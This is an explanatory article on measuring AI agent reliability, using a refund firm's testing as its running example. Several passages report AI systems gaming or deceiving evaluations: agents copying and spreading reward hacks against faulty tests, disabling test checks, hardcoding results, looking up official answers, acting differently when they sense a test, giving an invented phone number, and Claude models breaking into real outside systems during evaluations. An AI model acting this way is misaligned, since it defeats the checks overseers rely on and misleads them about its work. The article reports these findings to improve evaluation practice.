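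If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed, is 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average when there are few runs.

pass@k suits work in which somebody can check several attempts cheaply and keep the best, such as writing code that has good tests. It also suits a test for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. But it can make a poor agent look excellent. Brooker (2026) uses a 20-sided die as an example. The chance of rolling a particular number is 5% on one roll, 72% in 25 rolls and 99.4% in 100. For refunds pass@k is the wrong measure, because a failed first attempt may already have sent money to the wrong account.

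pass^k suits work in which people expect the same request to get the right result every time. It is not the share of customers who will receive bad service, though. If each customer makes one request, the steady and erratic agents will both mishandle about 200 in every 1,000, and the single-run score already predicts that. pass^k adds whether a success in testing is likely to happen again, which tells the firm whether the failures are predictable enough to send to staff.

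Real agents range widely between these two extremes. The table includes two coding models from Bjarnason and colleagues' tests. The Astra result comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer. The Qwen result comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds.

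| Model and type of work | k | One run | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, computer use | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Astra is close to the steady agent. It solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and failed six in all five, so only two tasks gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5, the best model on the business tasks, scored 66.5% on a single run and 47.5% on pass^20. An erratic agent with a 66.5% chance of solving each task would score about 0.03% on pass^20. Opus 5 therefore solves nearly half the tasks very consistently, and most of its failures come from the rest.

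For this reason, raising an agent's average score to the power k is not a reliable way to estimate pass^k. Anthropic's guide explains that a 75% success rate per run gives a 42% chance of three successes in a row. This holds for a single task, or for an agent with the same chance of success on every task. For any other agent with a 75% average, pass^3 is higher.

The choice of measure can also change how far apart agents seem. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve long sequences of software calls. The models all scored between 85.4% and 92.3% on pass@5, which counts a task as passed if at least one of the five runs succeeds, but ranged from 42.2% to 86.1% on pass^5, which requires all five to succeed.

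A steady overall score doesn't show that an agent is consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but in 16 of the cases it passed on some runs and failed on others. Those changes largely cancelled out in the overall score, but a user with one of the 16 problems would have noticed them.

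### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The firm's uncertainty depends on what it wants the score to describe. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), formalises the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. With enough repeated runs, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalised accuracy stays uncertain however many runs they do, because it also covers similar tasks outside the benchmark.

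The report recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, a statistical method that is common in other fields. In its simplest form, it estimates a model's chance p of answering a question correctly from two numbers:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The GLMM treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. It estimates the shape of that distribution along with each model's ability. Generalised accuracy is then the model's expected success over the whole distribution, including questions nobody has written yet.

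Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models. The models took GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). These benchmarks consist of questions rather than agent tasks, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how much agents vary.

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals, according to NIST's summary. The usual method takes a simple average and divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this gave much too wide an interval because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions, which benchmark accuracy doesn't involve. For generalised accuracy, the usual method was valid but gave the widest intervals. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and the GLMM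 gave the narrowest.

The GLMM is more precise because it makes more assumptions. One is that the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve. If a benchmark contains many easy questions and a few nearly impossible ones, this assumption may fit badly and the interval may be wrong. NIST says that GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and that these checks can also reveal problems with the benchmark.

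A GLMM can also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Their results were closer to the steady agent's on tables and closer to the erratic agent's on logic.

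Hardy and colleagues applied a related model to agent runs, adding terms for scaffolds and benchmarks. Their results suggest that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### When nobody sampled the tasks at random

Every interval for generalised accuracy depends on an assumption about where the tasks came from. Miller treats the benchmark as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population of questions. Real benchmarks are rarely built that way. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed had used random or stratified sampling, while 27.0% had relied at least partly on convenient existing material. An interval from a convenience sample describes a population of similar tasks, which may not be relevant to a buyer.

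*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example of how much the wrong mix of tasks can distort a result. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three-quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 65%. Running the agent thousands of times on the wrong mix would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong success rate.

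Related tasks cause a different problem, because they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. If the refund firm made its 50 tasks by writing five versions of each of ten requests, and an agent always passed or failed all five versions together, the firm would in effect have only ten tasks. The standard error at an 80% pass rate would be 12.6 points instead of 5.7.

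The firm chose ten requests from each of five groups, so its sample doesn't match its normal mix of work either. But it knows the mix and can correct for it. Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Type of request | Share of all requests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 60% | 9 of 10 |
| Part-paid by gift card | 15% | 8 of 10 |
| Damaged goods | 12% | 7 of 10 |
| Late returns | 8% | 6 of 10 |
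| Payment to a different account | 5% | 3 of 10 |

The agent passed 33 of the 50 tasks, or 66%. Weighting each group by its share of real requests gives 81%, with a standard error of about 6.4 points. Nearly 80% of the remaining variance comes from ordinary returns, because they make up 600 of every 1,000 requests but are represented by only ten tasks.

The Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate on payments to a different account runs from 11% to 60%. Even 60% is far too low for unsupervised payments, so the firm can send these requests to staff without testing any more of them. For ordinary returns, the interval runs from 60% to 98%, which is too wide for the firm to decide whether the agent can handle them unsupervised. If the firm tested 200 randomly chosen ordinary returns and the agent again passed 90%, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. The firm could then compare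 that range with the failure rate it set before the test.

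## Changing the conditions to see whether the score holds

Suppose the refund firm has now tested 200 ordinary returns and found that its agent completes between 85% and 93% of them. In all 200 runs, the instructions had the same wording, the order database had the same layout, and the payment service never failed. In daily use, customers will type in a hurry, the firm will update its database, and the payment service will sometimes time out. The firm can learn how much each of these matters by changing one condition at a time and rerunning the same requests.

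The firm also has to rerun its requests with nothing changed. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every request, two identical runs will produce different results on 32% of the requests, on average. So if the firm rewords its requests and a third of the results change, the new wording may have had no effect. A fall in the overall success rate is better evidence that the wording matters, provided the fall is larger than the differences in success rate between unchanged runs.

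### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The fullest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Princeton researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They began with four questions that engineers ask about aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars: whether the system behaves the same way each time, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

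| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
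| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How well it holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
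| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, the web-research benchmark, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults. They ran each task five times unchanged and wrote five rewordings of it. In further runs, they altered data formats or injected faults into 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules.

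### Consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeeded. The score for the whole benchmark is:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, so it scores 1. The erratic agent, which solves each task in 80% of its runs, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, although both agents have the same average success rate.

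Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency gives full marks to an agent that fails every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists one agent with an accuracy of only 16.7% whose outcome consistency, 0.80, is higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. A buyer should therefore always read the consistency score together with the accuracy.

The number of runs also affects the score. If the erratic agent attempts each task five times, it will succeed on all five runs for about a third of the tasks by luck, and those tasks will look perfectly consistent. Its expected score is about 0.49 with five runs and approaches 0.36 only with many more. The score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate this long-run value, which is reasonable as long as all compared scores use the same number of runs.

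Figures from the study's first version are not comparable with the current ones. The original formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted as no better than three. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores in the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87.

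Agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than the same order. For many refunds, it doesn't matter whether the agent looks up the policy or the purchase first. But the agent must check the customer's identity before it pays the refund. The firm can test that rule directly, which is more useful than an overall score for action order.

### Rewordings, new formats and failing tools

The three robustness metrics share one formula:

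robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, up to a maximum of 1

If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 68% when the firm rewords the requests, its prompt robustness is 0.68 ÷ 0.80, or 0.85. This 15% drop in successes means a 60% rise in failures, from 200 to 320 in every 1,000 requests. A fall from 20% to 17% would also give 0.85, so the firm should keep both success rates as well as the ratio.

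The cap of 1 creates a small downward bias. It removes chance gains after a change but not chance losses, so an agent that the change doesn't affect will average slightly below 1. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task that flips in every run moves accuracy by nearly four points, so the difference between 0.96 and 1.00 means little.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to look like real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness in the tracker ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, a wider spread than the researchers found for most other changes among recent models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has few possible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, while an agent searching the web can misread a question and start searching for the wrong thing. This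 is encouraging for the refund firm, though the τ-bench result comes from 26 airline tasks.

A rewording can also change the difficulty of a task. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. In a refund test, replacing "send it back" with "swap it" could change which policy applies. Someone who knows the policy should read every rewording before the agent sees it.

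To test how models handle a different environment, the researchers changed the format of the data but kept its meaning. In the airline tasks, for instance, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. To test how models handle faults, they simulated time-outs, server errors, refused connections and damaged responses. Most models scored close to 1 on both metrics, and eight of the 15 scored 1.00 for faults. The researchers conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully.

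The fault test was gentler than "20%" suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

That is about 2% of calls, so an agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one error. The high scores show that rare errors did little harm, but they don't show how an agent would cope with a payment service that is down for an hour.

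The refund firm should also test a fault that the study did not include, in which the payment service sends the money but times out before confirming the payment. An agent that tries again will pay the customer twice. A generic test would reward retrying, but here the agent should check the transaction record first.

### Confidence and the severity of failures

The firm would like its agent to send doubtful cases to staff, but calibration alone won't make that possible. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the failures. Finding them requires discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

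In the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has one of the two lowest scores, 0.54. Its Brier score is also poor for its accuracy. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

An agent with 80% accuracy that reports 80% confidence every time scores 1 − (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.64), or 0.84. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, so its individual confidence ratings did worse than if it had reported its average accuracy every time.

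Results were especially weak on τ-bench, which tests customer service. Most models' confidence ratings did not help distinguish successful tasks from failed ones, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did so modestly. The researchers also asked for confidence after the agent had finished, when a refund would already have been paid. The refund firm needs a rating before payment. Until an agent gives useful ratings, the firm should send cases to staff by fixed rules, such as the size of the refund or a change of account.

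For safety, GPT-4o assigned each violation a severity, which the researchers converted to 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The combined score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

An agent that breaks a minor rule in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 5% of tasks. The firm could easily accept the first agent and reject the second. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, and this formula can hide them too. Their counts of violations may also be too low, since model judges can miss most of the defects that people find in customer transactions.

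### What improved and what barely did

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Outcome consistency improved little. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

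Accuracy climbed over about two years, but overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

The comparison between reliability and accuracy is less clear than it looks, because their scales leave different amounts of room for improvement. All 15 agents scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall reliability score had little room to rise. Other parts of the score rise with accuracy, without any separate work on reliability. If the erratic agent's success rate rose from 80% to 95% on every task, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 0.81. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are therefore more convincing than the gap between the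 two overall trends.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. If it kept rising at the same rate, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers expect further gains to get harder, with the step from 99% to 99.9% taking about as much work as the step from 90% to 99%. This is a forecast, because they have no measurements at those levels yet.

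### Objections to measuring reliability separately

An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so if models keep improving, accuracy might eventually make most of these metrics unnecessary. According to the study, this holds for an agent with 100% accuracy, but current agents are well short of that. Until they reach it, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different precautions, as the steady and erratic agents do.

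How accurate an agent needs to be depends on the work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that, for high-stakes work without supervision, reliability stops being a concern only at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. That range is their judgement, and it seems too strict for many refunds. At 99.9%, one request in 1,000 goes wrong. A firm can absorb the occasional mistake on a $54 water bottle, but it might not survive many mistaken payments of $50,000. Limiting how much the agent can pay without approval may protect the firm more than improving its accuracy further.

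Consistency can also be undesirable. A tool for generating ideas is useless if it produces the same list every time, and an agent that tries different approaches may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The researchers let users leave out metrics that aren't relevant to their work. That is sensible, but it means no single reliability ranking will suit every buyer. The refund firm should decide which metrics matter before it sees the results, as it did with its acceptable failure rate.

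A more serious limitation is that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and changing the scaffold can change how the models rank. The study also cautions that setting the temperature to zero, where a model allowed it, may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments make this less of a concern, because scores in them varied at least as much at zero as at normal settings. These limitations don't weaken the case for the method, but the firm shouldn't assume that a model will rank the same in its own agent as it does in the tracker.

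### Unfamiliar software

Renaming a few data fields changes an agent's surroundings only slightly. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in software that benchmarks rarely include. Its benchmark, GauntletBench, has 20 tasks in each of five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the 100 tasks. People without expert knowledge succeeded on over 80%, so the tasks were feasible.

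This is a large gap, but unfamiliarity is only one possible cause. The tasks also depend heavily on vision and require skills such as following events over time and reasoning about objects in three dimensions. An agent that is weak at 3D reasoning would struggle in a 3D modeller even if it knew the menus well. GauntletBench therefore shows that success in common applications doesn't carry over to this kind of work, but not how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar software.

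For a cleaner experiment, the refund firm could give the agent the same 200 returns in a second copy of the order system, with the same functions but different menus and page layouts. If the success rate drops, the new layout is the likely reason, and the firm will know to repeat the test before each redesign.

### Customers who don't volunteer information

The customers in most service benchmarks are language models following a brief, and they tend to be helpful. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026) measures how agents perform when the customers are less helpful. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent must book a trip with two flights, a hotel and an attraction. The hotel stay must match the flights, and the total must stay within the budget. Each task includes about 2,000 tempting options that don't fit.

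The agents attempted the tasks with generic simulated customers and with more realistic ones based on studies of how people behave. The realistic customers write short messages, give details such as preferences only when asked, and correct mistakes curtly without helping the agent recover. Some are terse, some neutral and some impatient. The last column applies the robustness formula to the published pass rates.

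| Model | Generic customer | Realistic customer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% | 0.81 |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% | 0.44 |

Three of these ratios are lower than any prompt-robustness score in the Princeton tracker. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rewording the opening request covers only a small part of how customers vary. Even when the first message is clear, the agent can fail because it never asks for the customer's budget.

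The share of final bookings that met the customer's requirements fell by between 17% and 39% in relative terms. Scores for describing actions truthfully and ending the conversation properly barely changed, so an agent could sound just as competent while booking the wrong trip. Agents made and then cancelled bookings about twice as often, because they often acted before asking for missing details. They also admitted fewer mistakes. Sonnet 4.6's rate of acknowledging errors fell from 2.7% with the generic customer to 0.3% with the realistic one.

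Wang and colleagues identify the way customers disclose information as the most damaging behaviour, but for Sonnet 4.6 the short, blunt style did more harm, reducing the pass rate from 48% to 20%. Impatient customers did not reduce success, possibly because the agent could tell from their complaints that something was wrong.

Customers who were flexible about their departure date also made the task harder, though a test writer might well have chosen them as an easy case. Depending on the model, agents completed 27% to 62% of fixed-date tasks but only 8% to 33% of flexible ones. A flexible date creates more combinations of flights and hotels that have to fit together.

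The realistic customers are still language models, in this case Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used τ-bench to examine simulated users and concluded that they are unreliable substitutes for people. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, tests with simulated users underestimate agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. If so, a firm can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points from each.

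The refund firm can use its records of real conversations to count how often customers left out the order number, changed their minds or stopped replying, and include those behaviours in its tests at the same rates. The agent's habit of acting first and correcting itself later is more worrying for refunds than for hotel bookings, because a payment may be impossible to cancel.

### Adding other agents

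A firm might add agents to catch each other's errors. If three agents each judge 80% of requests correctly, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all fail on the same requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that agents built on language models often share training data and make related mistakes, so the firm should test the group rather than calculate its accuracy from individual scores.

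Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular test inputs and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

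When working alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Those two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which problem they were solving, so Vaid also controlled what went into the file. With no accepted cheat in the file, 44% of the Luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went up from 17% to 58%. Luna's 44% with no cheat in the file is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced that difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received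 that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, although they had no teammates to copy.

The label affected whether agents copied a cheat, but so did seeing a method that worked. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and 68% still copied it when a note said that an audit had reversed the decision. Catching cheats also gave limited protection when they stayed in the file for other agents to read. In a second experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them went on to cheat.

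Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the setting may affect which models resist. About four-fifths of the sessions used Luna, and every task was a programming problem.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled work. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with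 20% when the cheat was still unlabelled.

Nobody has shown that refund agents behave this way, but the firm could easily find out. If its agents share a log of past cases, it can add an invented case in which an agent skipped the identity check and the system marked the refund as approved. It can then compare how often agents skip the check with and without that entry. Testing each agent with an empty log would miss the problem.

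### When an agent recognises a test

Testing under varied conditions assumes that the agent would act the same way in real work, but an agent may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with publicly available weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between evaluation and real use. That doesn't mean the models act on the distinction.

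Evidence is mixed on whether a model's sense of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened that sense. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In 2026, one group found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. Another group added such remarks to models' written reasoning or removed them, and found at most small effects on their answers. That study covered only models with public weights and only awareness that they put into words. A good safety score may therefore overstate how carefully an agent will act in use, though nobody can yet say by how much in general.

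Evaluators can at least remove obvious clues. In the Princeton study, some file paths originally contained the name GAIA, which revealed that the agent was taking a well-known benchmark. The researchers later removed the name. The refund firm should not name customers "Test User" or number orders from 1 to 50. It can also run the same requests with and without telling the agent that it is being tested, and compare how often the agent checks identities or refuses requests.

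An agent can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Before the refund firm tells its agent that no real money will move during a test, it should make sure that the payment tool can't send any.

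## Reading transcripts and testing agents on real work

By this stage the refund firm has transcripts of thousands of runs. The score for each run records only a pass or a fail, while the transcript shows how the agent reached that result. Reading it sometimes shows that a pass should have been a fail, or that a fault in the test caused a fail.

### What turned up in 1,634 transcripts

While building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues logged 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, far more than a team can read. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that researchers describe in a rubric. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research).

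In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent had found the official answer online, on Hugging Face or in an archive of research papers. Other agents guessed a likely answer from common patterns instead of searching. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some wrote a plausible result into their code to pass the tests. A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish these shortcuts from honest work.

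The failures were just as hard to interpret. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one fault in its environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a code library that wouldn't load. An agent can recover from such a fault and then fail for another reason, so a tester who doesn't read the transcripts can't tell whether the fault caused the failure.

On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. Some of those instructions contradicted each other. AssistantBench's instructions required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's required them to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. A refund agent could easily face the same problem if the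 supplier's prompt and the firm's policy differ on how to handle doubtful cases.

Agents that corrected a mistake partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that checking helps, since easier tasks may also be easier to check. The refund firm can test whether it does by rerunning the same requests with its agent required to reread the order before paying.

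Kapoor and colleagues also searched transcripts from the airline set of τ-bench and found that some agents had seen test material before they started. The benchmark's official code includes a scaffold that shows the agent a few worked examples, and some of those examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. This invalidated the scaffold's results, and the researchers, who had already paid for the runs, withdrew it from their analysis. The refund firm should check its suppliers' prompts for the same problem, particularly if it sent them sample requests during the sale.

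### How often agents cheat

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task.

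| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

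These figures count only successful cheating that the search detected, so they are minimums. The first three are too small to affect an overall score much, but the last could change a ranking, since leading agents are often only a few points apart. An average can also hide one model that cheats far more than the rest, so the firm should count cheating separately for each agent.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help people cover more of them. They also recommend closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. Finally, they suggest that benchmark designers agree on what agents may use. Otherwise, one tester may treat a web search as cheating while another treats it as resourcefulness, and their scores won't be comparable.

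The refund firm's test also has a loophole. Because the firm is testing agents on past requests, its order system may still contain a note that an employee refunded $54.04 on a certain day. An agent that reads the note can copy the decision without applying the policy. The firm should remove such notes from the test system, then search the transcripts for any that the agent still found.

### Checking the model that reads the transcripts

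A model that reads transcripts can raise false alarms and can miss real violations. Two measures describe these errors:

precision = real violations flagged ÷ all runs flagged

recall = real violations flagged ÷ all real violations

Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the runs that Docent had flagged, which checks precision. Recall is harder to check because the violations Docent missed are in runs it did not flag, which nobody has a reason to open. Finding them requires reading a random sample of the unflagged runs too.

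Suppose the model reads 1,000 of the firm's transcripts and flags 60 for skipping the identity check. Employees read all 60 and confirm 45, so precision is 75%. They then read 100 of the 940 unflagged transcripts, picked at random, and find three more violations. At that rate, the model missed about 28 violations, and its recall is 45 ÷ 73, or 62%. But three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 10 to 79, which corresponds to recall between 36% and 82%.

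Reading more unflagged runs would narrow that range, but this is slow when violations are rare. A quicker supplement is to copy some clean transcripts, delete the identity check from each, and see how many the model catches. This tests only the kinds of violation someone thought to plant. If a violation leaves a trace in the firm's records, such as a refund with no identity check logged before it, a database query will find every case without a model.

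Even people who know what to look for miss problems. In the app-publishing experiment described below, the agent gave Apple an invented phone number. The researchers checked on the agent once a day and studied its transcript afterwards, but found the number only in a later round of review.

### What each failure costs

Transcripts also show differences between agents with the same score. Kapoor and colleagues compare an agent that declines to answer with one that leaks a user's credit card details online while attempting the task, both of which score zero on web benchmarks. The transcripts contained real harmful failures, including agents that paid for a flight with the wrong card.

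An invented example shows how much this can matter to the refund firm. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests and fail to complete 200. The cautious agent passes all 200 to staff, who spend a few minutes on each, at a cost of $5 per request. The bold agent passes 150 to staff and pays 50 wrong refunds of $200 each, which the firm never gets back.

cost of failures = $5 × requests passed to staff + $200 × wrong refunds

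| Agent | Completed | Passed to staff | Wrong refunds | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 800 | 200 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Bold | 800 | 150 | 50 | $10,750 |
| Nearly perfect | 994 | 0 | 6 | $1,200 |

The first two agents both score 80%, but the bold one's failures cost more than ten times as much as the cautious one's. Having staff handle all 1,000 requests would cost $5,000, so the firm would be better off with no agent than with the bold one. The third agent gets 99.4% of requests right but still costs slightly more than the cautious one, because one wrong refund costs as much as passing 40 requests to staff.

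The exact sums depend on the $200 figure, but of the first two agents, the cautious one is cheaper whenever a wrong refund costs the firm more than the $5 for passing a request to staff. The calculation leaves out the price of running each agent, mistakes by staff, and customers who give up while waiting. It also assumes that the cautious agent can identify which 200 requests to pass on. In the Princeton reliability tests, most models were weak at this on customer-service tasks.

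### Why benchmarks and real work diverge

Testing an agent on past requests in a copy of the order system is closer to the job than any public benchmark, but it is still a test in which the grader determines when each task ends. Some researchers have therefore begun to give agents long tasks in the real world and closely study what happens. Kapoor and 16 co-authors named this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation usually has one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and the researchers judge the result mainly by reading the transcript.

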